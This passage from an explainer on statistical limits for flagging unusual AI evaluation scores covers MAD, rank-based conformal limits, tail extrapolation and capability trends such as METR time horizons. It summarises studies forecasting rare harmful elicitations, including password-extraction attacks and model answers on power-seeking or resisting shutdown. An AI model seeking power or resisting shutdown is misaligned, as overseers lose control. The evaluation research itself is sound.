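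When a spread estimate shrinks to zero like this, Rousseeuw calls it implosion, as opposed to the explosion that a distant outlier causes in the SD. Implosion happens whenever more than half the scores are equal, at zero or any other value. Well-defended models and nearly solved benchmarks tend to produce such ties. Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)*, a page of software documentation, warns more generally that the method can be too aggressive with values that aren't extremely different.

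Replacing the zero with some small number avoids the breakdown, but the false-flag rate then depends entirely on the number chosen. Using the counts works better here. Across the eight models, 4 of 1,600 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.25 percent. If a new model has the same rate and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is 39 percent, of at least two is 9 percent, and of at least three is 1.4 percent. Flagging three or more successes therefore gives a false-flag rate close to the two-SD rule's one-sided rate of 2.3 percent. This assumes that the 0.25 percent rate is exact and that ordinary models share one true rate. If their rates differ, three or more successes will occur more than 1.4 percent of the time.

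The zeros could also be wrong. If a broken harness had recorded no successes for five of the eight models, the MAD rule would flag the three that were tested properly. A high breakdown point protects against bad scores only when most of the scores are sound.

### How the detectors compare

Simulations by Bardet and Dimby show the trade-off between masking and false flags most clearly. Ordinary limits are set for single values, so they widened the limits until a sample of 100 half-normal values (normal values with the minus signs removed) should have only about a 0.7 percent chance of producing any flag. They then applied the same limits to other distributions and to samples whose five largest values they had raised by 10. The table gives the share of samples with at least one flag.

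| Detector | Clean half-normal | Clean exponential | Clean log-normal | Half-normal, five raised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and SD | 0.2% | 11% | 52% | 0% |
| Tukey's fence | 2.2% | 49% | 94% | 100% |
| Median and MAD | 2.3% | 62% | 98% | 100% |
| Bardet and Dimby's detector | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 99.8% |

The SD limits missed the five raised values in every sample, while the MAD limits flagged at least one every time. But with clean exponential data, the MAD limits produced false flags in nearly six times as many samples as the SD limits.

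Bardet and Dimby's own detector avoids most of this trade-off by comparing gaps between neighbouring values instead of distances from the centre. It sorts the values, divides each of the largest by the one below it, and raises a flag if one ratio is much bigger than expected from the others. It found the raised values in 81 percent of log-normal samples but only 7 percent of Cauchy samples. It also assumes values with no upper bound, which rules out percentages unless the evaluator changes the scale, and its guarantees are for large samples. It might suit costs or task lengths across thousands of prompts, but not a record of eight models.

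Jones tested sample sizes closer to those of AI evaluation. He simulated perception experiments with 8, 32 or 128 participants, up to half of whom did not follow the instructions, and ran each combination 2,000 times with eight detectors. With eight participants, most detectors could not identify more than one outlier. The MAD and a related measure, Sn, still found most outliers, but they raised more false flags when there were few or none. Jones suggests that a wider limit for small samples might fix this, but he did not test it.

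Sn performed best overall. To calculate it, the evaluator finds each score's median distance from all the others, takes the median of those distances, and multiplies it by a scaling factor. Sn doesn't use a centre, so it doesn't assume symmetry. Among the eight attack success rates, the typical median distance is 1, but the rates of 28 and 30 have median distances of 25 and 27, so Sn also flags both. On Jones's data, its advantage over the MAD was small.

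Jones endorses the advice of Leys and colleagues, with the reservation about skew. The advice is right for the problem they addressed, in which researchers screen a finished data set for bad values. When an evaluator judges a new model, however, a valid score from an ordinary model may lie far out in a real tail, and Leys and colleagues give no false-flag rate for that case.

### Adjusting the factor 1.4826

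One proposed improvement keeps the MAD but replaces 1.4826 with a factor suited to the data. In *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017) credit Leys and colleagues with suggesting 1 divided by the 75th percentile of the underlying distribution. The three engineers, who worked at Twitter, found that production data there were seldom normal and often had several peaks. For data with many anomalies, they removed seasonal patterns and then ran a version of the generalized ESD test, described in the previous section, with the median and the MAD in place of the mean and SD.

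Pang and colleagues compared limits at three SDs, three scaled MADs and Tukey's fences on data from 46 lithium-ion battery cells. They labelled every charging cycle, about 845 per cell, by hand as normal or anomalous. On one cell they examined in detail, the SD and MAD limits each passed about 99.4 percent of normal cycles, while Tukey's fences wrongly flagged up to 5 percent. On a measure combining voltage and capacity, all three methods caught the two major anomalies and missed the two minor ones. When the data were not normally distributed, scaling the MAD by 1.4826 produced more false flags than using a factor calculated from the 75th percentile of the distribution rescaled to a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

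The result makes sense, but it doesn't make the MAD suitable for short baselines. For the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the standardized 75th percentile is 0.4416, so the scaling factor is 2.26. Two MADs scaled by this factor equal two SDs, and the false-flag rate returns to 4.1 percent. The match fails for skewed data. With exponential scores, the scaled MAD is 1.25 SDs.

The evaluator also has to know the distribution. If they estimate the factor by standardizing the baseline scores with their own mean and SD, the outliers affect the limits again. The eight attack success rates have a mean of 9.25, an SD of 12.2 and, by R's default method, a 75th percentile of 10. The standardized percentile is therefore 0.061 and the factor is 16.3. This raises the upper limit from 6 to 35.6, which is too high to flag the scores of 28 and 30.

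## Can limits be set from quantiles instead?

Limits can be set from quantiles if the baseline has at least 19 scores. An evaluator can use one of the highest past scores as the upper limit and keep average coverage at 95 percent whatever the shape of the tail, as long as the scores are exchangeable. With fewer than 19 scores, even the highest is too low a limit, so the evaluator has to calculate a higher one from a formula for the tail, which requires assumptions about the tail's shape that quantiles avoid.

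### The 95th percentile of a short record

Flagging any new score above the 95th percentile of past scores raises far too many flags when there are few past scores. For the six benchmark scores from the first section (62, 64, 65, 67, 68 and 70), the default method in R gives a 95th percentile of 69.5. An ordinary seventh score has a 1 in 7 chance of exceeding 70 and a 2 in 7 chance of exceeding 68, so its chance of exceeding 69.5 is between 14 and 29 percent, rather than the intended 5 percent.

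A limit set at the 95th percentile of past scores can flag more than 5 percent of ordinary new scores, and the excess shrinks slowly as the record grows. With 20 past scores, the limit is the 19th lowest, and an ordinary new score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5 percent. With 100 past scores, the limit is the 95th lowest, and the probability is 6/101, or 5.9 percent.

The percentile is also an imprecise estimate, because few scores fall near it. For large n, the standard error of the 95th percentile is about

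√(0.95 × 0.05/n)/f,

where f is the height of the density curve at that percentile. This comes to 2.1 SDs divided by √n for normal scores and 4.4 SDs divided by √n for exponential ones. If the scores really are normal, the mean plus 1.645 SDs estimates the same point with a standard error of only 1.5 SDs divided by √n. The empirical percentile then needs nearly twice as many scores for the same precision.

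### A limit set by rank

A small change to the percentile removes the excess of false flags. Suppose that n baseline scores and one new score are exchangeable and that no two are equal. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It lies at or below the k-th lowest baseline score exactly when its own rank is k or lower, so

P(new score ≤ k-th lowest baseline score) = k/(n + 1).

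If the evaluator will accept a false-flag rate of α, k/(n + 1) has to be at least 1 − α, so the smallest k that works is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Statisticians call the resulting limit a conformal limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives this proof and adds that the limit is infinite when α is below 1/(n + 1), because the formula then gives a rank higher than n.

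With α at 5 percent, n + 1 must be at least 20, so the shortest usable baseline has 19 scores, and the limit is the highest of them. An evaluator who wants to flag 2.5 percent on each side needs 39 scores, and the limits are the lowest and the highest. For the six benchmark scores, the lowest and highest are 62 and 70, and an ordinary new score would fall outside those limits 2 times in 7.

Rounding makes the limit slightly conservative at some sample sizes. As the number of scores increases from 19 to 38, the one-sided limit stays at the highest score and the false-flag rate falls from 5.0 to 2.6 percent. At 39 scores, the limit drops to the second-highest score and the rate returns to 5.0 percent.

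An evaluator can get two-sided limits from 19 scores. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator chooses a reference value, say 65 percent, and then measures each score's distance from it. A new score gets a flag if its distance is the largest of the 20. The total false-flag rate is 5 percent, but with skewed scores most of the false flags will fall on one side.

### What ranking avoids and what it loses

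The derivation uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for every distribution in the earlier tables, including those with an infinite SD. The choice of scale also doesn't matter, because percentages, log-odds and logarithms all put the scores in the same order and so give the same limit.

Ties do no harm either. Suppose 19 past models all resisted every attack in a red-teaming test. The limit is zero, and the evaluator flags a new model if a single attack succeeds. The median-based rule did the same with a baseline full of zeros and had no known false-flag rate. Here the rate is at most 5 percent, because an ordinary new model is no more likely than any of the others to be the one with a success. (This requires the same number of attacks on every model.)

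In the doctoral thesis *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, Dewolf (2024) calls conformal prediction the only framework that deserves the title "distribution-free". That may be fair for methods that attach uncertainty to machine-learning predictions, but for a plain list of scores, the idea is much older than the name "conformal prediction".

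Even when the scores are normal, a limit set by rank detects faults almost as well as one that assumes normality. Suppose a fault raises a new score by three true SDs. With 19 baseline scores, a limit at the highest score catches the fault about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for the one-sided 95 percent prediction limit, which assumes normality.

When scores have a longer tail, the limit has to be further out to keep the same coverage, sometimes a long way. In a quarter of baselines of 19 scores, the maximum is more than 2.2 SDs above the true mean if the scores are normal, and more than 3.2 SDs above it if they are exponential. When the limit is that far out, moderate faults go unnoticed.

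Bad baseline scores cause masking here too. If a harness fault has given one of 19 past models a success rate of 95 percent, the limit is 95 percent and the rule is useless. Longer baselines tolerate a few such scores. With 59 scores, the limit for a 5 percent false-flag rate is the third highest, so two inflated scores can't push it above the highest sound one. In general, the limit tolerates bad scores in about 5 percent of the baseline, compared with nearly half for the median and the MAD.

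A rank also doesn't measure how far a score is from the others. With 19 baseline scores, a new score just above the maximum gets the same flag as one ten times as high, and neither can count as rarer than one in 20. That limit on rarity becomes a serious problem when the evaluator checks many metrics. For 30 metrics, the Bonferroni rate of 1 in 600 per metric would require 599 past models.

The evaluator can avoid this by ranking one number per model instead of 30. One option is to fix a centre and a scale for each metric in advance, and record each model's largest scaled distance from the centre on any metric. If the models are exchangeable, so are these maxima, and 19 of them are enough for a 5 percent false-flag rate across all 30 metrics together. A flag then means that the model is unusual on at least one metric, and the evaluator has to look up which.

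### Average coverage and the baseline in hand

As with the normal prediction limits, the 95 percent is an average over all possible baselines. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only this average, and that how often an evaluator gets a baseline with coverage well below 95 percent depends on the spread around it.

The spread has an exact formula. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method uses only ranks, so one can analyse it as though the scores were distributed evenly between 0 and 1. The share of ordinary scores below the k-th lowest of n independent baseline scores then follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on that range. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) gives the parameters as k and n + 1 − k. The mean is therefore k/(n + 1), the average coverage derived above.

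When the limit is the highest baseline score, the chance that it covers less than 90 percent of ordinary scores does not depend on the shape of their distribution. Coverage is that low only if every baseline score is below the 90th percentile of ordinary scores. For 19 independent scores, the probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 percent.

| Baseline scores | Average false-flag rate, limit at the highest | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that coverage is below 95% |
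|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 13.5% | 37.7% |
| 39 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 13.5% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

About one in seven evaluators with 19 past scores will therefore get more than twice the intended number of false flags, and will be unable to tell this from the scores. The normal prediction limit for 19 scores also has a similar problem, with coverage below 90 percent in about 10 percent of baselines even when the scores are normally distributed.

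### Sample sizes for a firmer guarantee

Some evaluators will want to be confident in limits set from the one baseline they have. They can use tolerance limits, which are defined by two percentages: the share of the population the limits should contain and the confidence that they do. In the 1940s, the American statistician Wilks worked out the sample sizes they require.

Suppose the evaluator wants 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of ordinary scores lie below the highest baseline score. This fails only if all n scores come from the lower 95 percent of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. The requirement is

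0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05/log 0.95 = 58.4,

and the evaluator needs 59 scores.

Limits on both sides, at the lowest and highest scores, need more. The share of the population between them has the same distribution as the share below the second-highest score, because in both cases two of the n + 1 gaps between ranked scores lie outside. The second-highest score is below the 95th percentile if at most one of the n scores is above it, which has probability

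0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹.

This first falls below 5 percent at n = 93.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) treats conformal limits as a conditional version of Wilks's method. For a single list of scores, the calculations are the same. An evaluator with 59 scores can set the limit at the third-highest score for an average false-flag rate of 5 percent, or at the highest score to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no more than 5 percent.

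Few evaluators have 59 past models that they could plausibly treat as exchangeable. A public leaderboard may list that many, but they will differ in size, developer and year, and several may be closely related. It is easier to get enough data from repeated runs of one model or from thousands of prompts, but limits set from those data apply to runs or prompts, not to models.

### Limits beyond the largest score

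Ranking past scores can't set limits for events rarer than any in the record. A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then receive billions more after release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* gives the example of OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model shows certain behaviours on realistic prompts but loses resolution as the behaviours become rare.

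Extreme value theory deals with this by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. For most distributions that statisticians use, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution. An earlier section used this curve, which has scale σ and tail index ξ, to diagnose tails.

The evaluator first chooses a threshold u and counts the scores above it, N out of n. The next step is to fit σ and ξ to the N excesses. The estimated chance that a score exceeds a higher level x is the share above the threshold multiplied by the curve:

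P(score > x) = (N/n)·(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to the desired false-flag rate p and solving for x gives the limit:

x = u + (σ/ξ)·[(N/(np))^ξ − 1].

When ξ is zero, the limit becomes u + σ·log(N/(np)), with a natural logarithm.

The tail index has little effect on limits within the range of the data but a large effect on limits far beyond it. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 scores and sets the threshold so that 100 lie above it. The standard error of the index is then about 0.1, so an estimate of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. The table shows the limit's distance above the threshold in multiples of σ.

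| Tail index ξ | Limit for 1 score in 100 | Limit for 1 score in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 14.9 |

The record contains about ten scores beyond the first limit and probably none beyond the second, so the second limit depends entirely on the formula. The table somewhat overstates the uncertainty because it holds σ fixed, whereas errors in σ and ξ partly cancel.

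A baseline of models gives the method very little data. The earlier interval for ξ from 40 past models runs from −0.62 to 0.62, so the limit that flags 1 score in 600 could lie anywhere from 1.5σ to 34σ above the threshold.

### Where to put the threshold

A low threshold provides more excesses, but some of them belong to the body of the distribution and may not follow the tail's curve, while a high threshold leaves too few to fit. Suppose the scores are normal and the evaluator fits an exponential tail, which means fixing ξ at zero. The true limit for 1 score in 10,000 is 3.72 SDs above the mean. The fitted limit averages about 4.55 SDs with the threshold at the 90th percentile and about 3.89 with it at the 99th.

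The higher threshold gives the more accurate answer on average, but it leaves only ten excesses out of 1,000 scores, which raises the standard error of the limit from about 0.3 to 0.5 SDs. The lower threshold puts the limit at 4.55 SDs, where the false-flag rate is about 1 in 380,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. An evaluator could easily miss this error because the limit raises almost no false flags, but it also misses faults that it should catch.

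### A direct test on red-teaming data

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compares tail extrapolation with a method based on the mean and SD. Both use a small evaluation set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the much larger number of prompts a model receives after release. This is the same statistical problem as placing a limit beyond the largest past score.

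They first converted each prompt's elicitation probability p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which has no upper or lower bound. A probability of one in a million gives a ψ of −2.6, 1 percent gives −1.5, and 50 percent gives 0.4. They then took the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and plotted the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score against the score itself. A straight line through these ten points, extended to a share of 1/n, gives the forecast for n prompts. This amounts to choosing the tenth-highest score as a rough threshold and fixing the tail index at zero on the ψ scale.

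If the line has a slope of −2, for example, testing ten times as many prompts raises the highest expected ψ by about 1.15. If a model's highest elicitation probability among 1,000 prompts is 1 percent, we would expect its highest among 10,000 to be 23 percent.

The competing forecast used all the evaluation scores. Jones and colleagues took the mean and SD of ψ, assumed a normal distribution, and calculated the expected maximum of n draws. This baseline has a sensible scale, which a two-SD rule on raw probabilities would lack.

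The main experiment covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts on each topic. The evaluation sets contained between 100 and 1,000 prompts, and the simulated deployments between 10,000 and 90,000. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024 and several generations older than the current ones.

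The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 100. The first two rows are averages over the nine deployment sizes.

| Evaluation prompts | Ten highest scores | Mean and SD of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| All sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Forecasts extrapolated from the top ten were typically wrong by a factor of about 50, and those based on the mean and SD by a factor of about 250. Extrapolation underestimated the worst prompt in 34 percent of cases, while the mean and SD method did so in 72 percent. An unbiased forecast would underestimate it about half the time. Even after a sensible transformation, an evaluator who used the mean and SD to set a limit this far out would usually set it too low and get too many false flags.

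The extrapolation's advantage depends on the size of the evaluation set. Using ten times as many prompts substantially reduced its error but barely changed the error from using the mean and SD, because more data can't correct a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape. With only 100 evaluation prompts and 10,000 in deployment, the mean and SD did slightly better (2.10 against 2.15). The ten highest of 100 scores are the top tenth of the distribution, which may not be far enough into the tail, and a record of past models contains even fewer scores.

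Averaging also removed most of the extrapolation's advantage. In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, under 100,000 different system prompts. On single questions, the extrapolation had half the error of the mean and SD. When Jones and colleagues summarized each system prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods had similar errors. A benchmark score is an average over many more items, which may be why the mean and SD work better for benchmark scores than for individual prompts.

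In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the extrapolation with the simplest limit, the highest value seen so far. They repeatedly sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 10,000 prompts per topic. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3. The extrapolation reduced this to 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Some extrapolation is better than none, because the highest value seen so far is bound to be too low for a much larger set of prompts.

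### How far the result can carry

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their test. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, because testing billions of prompts would cost too much. Both sets came from the same source, so the experiment did not cover users who change their behaviour or attackers who adapt to the model. The forecast uses only ten scores, which makes it sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the evaluation set. That set may also be too small to show the extreme tail. They gave no uncertainty estimates. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases and further off in the rest.

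Most of their elicitation probabilities were for one fixed, hand-written answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer by sampling takes a lot of computation. Two later projects offer better inputs for the forecasts. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given prompt, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates of individual rare events could be used in the forecasts. Neither repeats the comparison with the mean and SD.

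Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran the hardest test so far in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the same forecasting method to eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using real user prompts labeled toxic in a public data set. The score was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the median forecast from 44 evaluation prompts was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

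This looks much worse than the 34 percent of underestimates in the original study, but the evaluation sets were less than half the size of the smallest in the original, and the factors come from the least favourable deployment size for each model. The prompts may matter more, because Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a topic from one set of instructions, which probably made them more alike than real users' prompts.

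Schwarzer and Niekum also explain where the errors come from. Even with a perfectly exponential tail, the ten highest scores are noisy, and the usual way of plotting them makes the forecast somewhat too high on average. A tail heavier than exponential makes the forecast too low, and one that bends towards a ceiling makes it too high.

The net error can change sign depending on the amount of data. For one small model and a similar offensive-word score, the average forecast was 2.5 units too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and 3.4 units too high with 25,000. One unit is the amount the score rises when prompts become 2.7 times rarer. In both cases, the deployment set was ten times as large as the evaluation set.

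The number of top scores used for the line has the same kind of effect as the threshold. The average error for reply length stayed small and changed sign at around 80 scores, but the average error for a measure of how improbable the replies were grew from 1.1 units with ten scores to 6.7 with 500. No single number of scores suited both measures, and an evaluator with one short record cannot find the right number.

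The last source of error is a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. If such prompts make up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that m evaluation prompts contain none while N deployment prompts contain at least one is

(1 − ε)^m·[1 − (1 − ε)^N].

In one experiment, users try to extract a password from a small model, and 0.32 percent of the prompts are specially optimized attacks. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 in deployment, there is an 82 percent chance that the evaluation contains no attacks but deployment contains at least one. The line fitted to the evaluation then describes only the ordinary prompts and is usually far too low.

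Replacing the straight line with a full generalized Pareto fit can correct for a curved tail, but the fit cannot account for a kind of prompt that never appeared. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose retraining the model until its tail becomes easier to forecast. Developers could do that, but it isn't an option for an outside evaluator who has to judge the model as it stands.

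## What happens to coverage when scores move between model versions?

When scores move from one version to the next, the coverage of the two-SD rule can be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If scores rise by the same amount each time, the rule eventually passes almost everything, including models that have become much worse. If scores grow by the same percentage each time, it flags every model that continues that growth. Both failures can occur without heavy tails or small samples, even in series with no randomness.

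When scores move between model versions, an ordinary score is one that continues the movement. Limits set by rank work poorly here because, if scores rise steadily, a limit at the highest of 19 past scores flags every new model instead of the expected one in 20.

### Scores that rise by equal steps

Suppose successive models score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, counted in steps of equal size. Their mean is (n + 1)/2 and their SD is √(n(n + 1)/12). The next model scores n + 1, which is (n + 1)/2 above the mean, so its distance in SDs is

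[(n + 1)/2]/√(n(n + 1)/12) = √(3(n + 1)/n).

When scores rise by the same amount with each model version, the size of the rise doesn't affect how many sample standard deviations the new score is from the mean of the past scores. The distance is exactly 2 with three past scores and 1.90 with five, and it falls towards √3, or about 1.73, as the record grows. With three or more past scores, an evaluator who recalculates the limits after each release will never see a flag, whether the models gain one point per version or ten.

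The false flags disappear because the SD now measures progress instead of scatter, but the rule also misses real faults. If five past models scored 50, 54, 58, 62 and 66, the mean is 58, the SD is 6.3, and the limits are 45.4 and 70.6. The trend predicts a score of 70 for the sixth model. If it scores 50 instead, it has lost everything gained since the first version, yet the rule doesn't flag it. The rule would also miss a fall to the first score in a longer record with the same trend, because the lower limit always lies below that score.

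Real scores scatter around their trend, so with a short record the upper limit can also flag ordinary models. In the example, that limit is less than a point above the expected score of 70. If the scatter has an SD of one point, the limit flags the next ordinary model about 30 percent of the time. With 20 past models, the gap between the expected score and the limit grows to 5.3 points, and such flags almost never occur. Coverage rises from about 70 percent to nearly 100 percent, although the models behave as before.

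### Scores that grow by equal percentages

The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 has a mean of 6.2 and an SD of 6.1, so its upper limit is 18.4. The only next value that continues the doubling is 32, which is 4.2 SDs above the mean and would be very rare under a normal curve.

When each score is r times the one before, with r > 1, a longer record puts the next score more SDs above the mean. The last few scores dominate the sum of squares, so the SD of a long record of n scores is roughly the next score divided by √((r² − 1)n). The next score is therefore about √((r² − 1)n) SDs above the mean, a distance that grows without limit as n increases. For a doubling series with 20 past scores, the distance is 7.8 SDs. Even with five past scores and a gain of only 10 percent per version, the next score is 2.1 SDs above the mean.

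Regressions are again invisible. The lower limit for the doubling series is −6.0, so a new model that scores zero passes.

Taking logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, which fixes this failure but brings back the earlier one. The base-2 logarithms of the five scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next value, 5, is only 1.90 SDs above their mean, so it is no longer falsely flagged. But the lower limit converts back to about 0.45, so a model that scores 1 where the trend predicts 32 still passes. To catch it, the evaluator has to fit the trend and measure how far each score lies from the fitted line.

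### METR's time horizons

METR's 50 percent time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, are a real series of this kind. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives them for six models, with wide 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
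| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The next model to judge is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes.

The six baseline values have a mean of 136.6 and an SD of 113.8, so the two-SD limit is 364 minutes. Opus 4.6 is 5.1 SDs above the mean, so it gets a flag.

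A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release date gives a doubling time of about 152 days and predicts a horizon of 400 minutes for Opus 4.6. The baseline models have a residual SD of 0.237 log units around the line, a factor of 1.27. The upper limit, two residual SDs above the line, is about 640 minutes, and Opus 4.6 still gets a flag.

This limit ignores the uncertainty of the line itself. A prediction interval allows for it, as it does for a plain mean, but a line needs two changes. The t distribution has n − 2 degrees of freedom, because the line has both a height and a slope, and the width gains a term for how far the new date lies from the middle of the old ones:

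predicted value ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here, s is the residual SD, x is the new release date, and x̄ is the average of the past dates. With six models, t is 2.78 and the square root is 1.18.

| Rule | Upper limit in minutes | Is 719 flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus two SDs | 364 | Yes |
| Log trend plus two residual SDs | 640 | Yes |
| 95% prediction limit around the log trend | 870 | No |

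According to the last calculation, an ordinary model would land at least this far above or below the trend about one time in ten. That describes Opus 4.6 more fairly than 5.1 SDs does, but it comes from six models and depends on which six are chosen. METR's table also contains a November 2023 version of GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Including it raises the limit of two residual SDs from 640 to about 980 minutes, while leaving GPT-4 out altogether raises it to about 820. Opus 4.6 falls within the limit in both cases, and the prediction limit rises to about 1,500 minutes.

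### A score that depends on the analysis

The six baseline scores also date from January, before METR corrected its method, while Opus 4.6's score of 719 minutes comes after the correction. On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than those of older models. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. If it took the full 20 percent off Opus 4.6, the model's score under the old method would have been about 900 minutes, just above the prediction limit of 870. The one rule that did not flag the model might then have flagged it.

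Other choices lower the score. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public. Excluding them changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10 percent, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40 percent to 7 hours 11 minutes (431 minutes), which is close to the trend. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks have a large effect on the estimate.

The curve itself has an odd weakness. METR assumes that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

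1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A few failures on very short tasks force the curve to be shallow, which pushes the point where it crosses 50 percent to the right. When METR replaced all results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. At 9 hours, or 540 minutes, it would pass both trend-based rules.

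METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of this, often a factor of two in each direction. The interval for Opus 4.5 alone extends to 729 minutes, which is higher than the score that got its successor flagged.

Results from newer models can't settle the question. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A later attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol gave no robust figure.

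### Anthropic's test for a bend in the trend

Anthropic has published a trend test that comes close to a flag for new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduces the Anthropic ECI (AECI), an internal version of the capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The AECI combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one number per model, using item response theory, a statistical method that places model ability and test difficulty on a single scale.

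Anthropic plots the AECI against release date, fits one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

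The range is so wide because the later line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so an error of one point in the difference between their scores changes the slope by about six points a year. Mythos Preview's score is also hard to estimate precisely, since few benchmarks are difficult enough for it. Anthropic acknowledges the large error bars and the small number of models, and does not claim to know whether the steeper slope will continue.

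The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, measures distance from the trend instead. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above it, or less than a month of progress, and Anthropic judged that gap to be within the historical trend's error bars.

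How unusual a 5.8-point gap from the line is depends on how closely the eight models follow it. If their release dates were evenly spaced and the next model came one interval later, a 5.8-point gap would fall outside 95 percent prediction limits only if the residual SD were below about 1.9 points. For a 1.0-point gap, the residual SD would have to be below about 0.3 points. Anthropic says the historical trend was steady enough for a meaningful departure to be detectable. That is plausible for Mythos Preview, but a slope ratio alone doesn't give a false-flag rate.

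Anthropic ran a walk-forward analysis to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. It refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then. This check could show how often new models look like breaks. If three of eight past models had looked like breaks, for example, a fourth would be weak evidence of a real change. The card describes the check but doesn't report how many models looked like breaks.

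The slope ratio can only detect acceleration, because Anthropic leaves out models that don't advance its capability frontier. It therefore excludes Opus 4.7, and would also exclude a model that had got much worse. This suits Anthropic's aim of ruling out an AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress. When the slope did change, Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains to human research. A flag should lead to this sort of enquiry, though outsiders can't verify Anthropic's conclusion because it withheld the details.

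Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures a model's distance from the trend in months. On an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, it places Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 is 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. An interval in months is easier to understand than a slope ratio, but one that excludes zero shows only that a model is ahead of the trend, and about half of ordinary models are too.

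Epoch AI also found that testers disagreed about Mythos Preview partly because they had used two versions with the same name. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and the version released to Anthropic's partners in April was much stronger. METR's tracker lists the early version.

### When the test changes instead of the model

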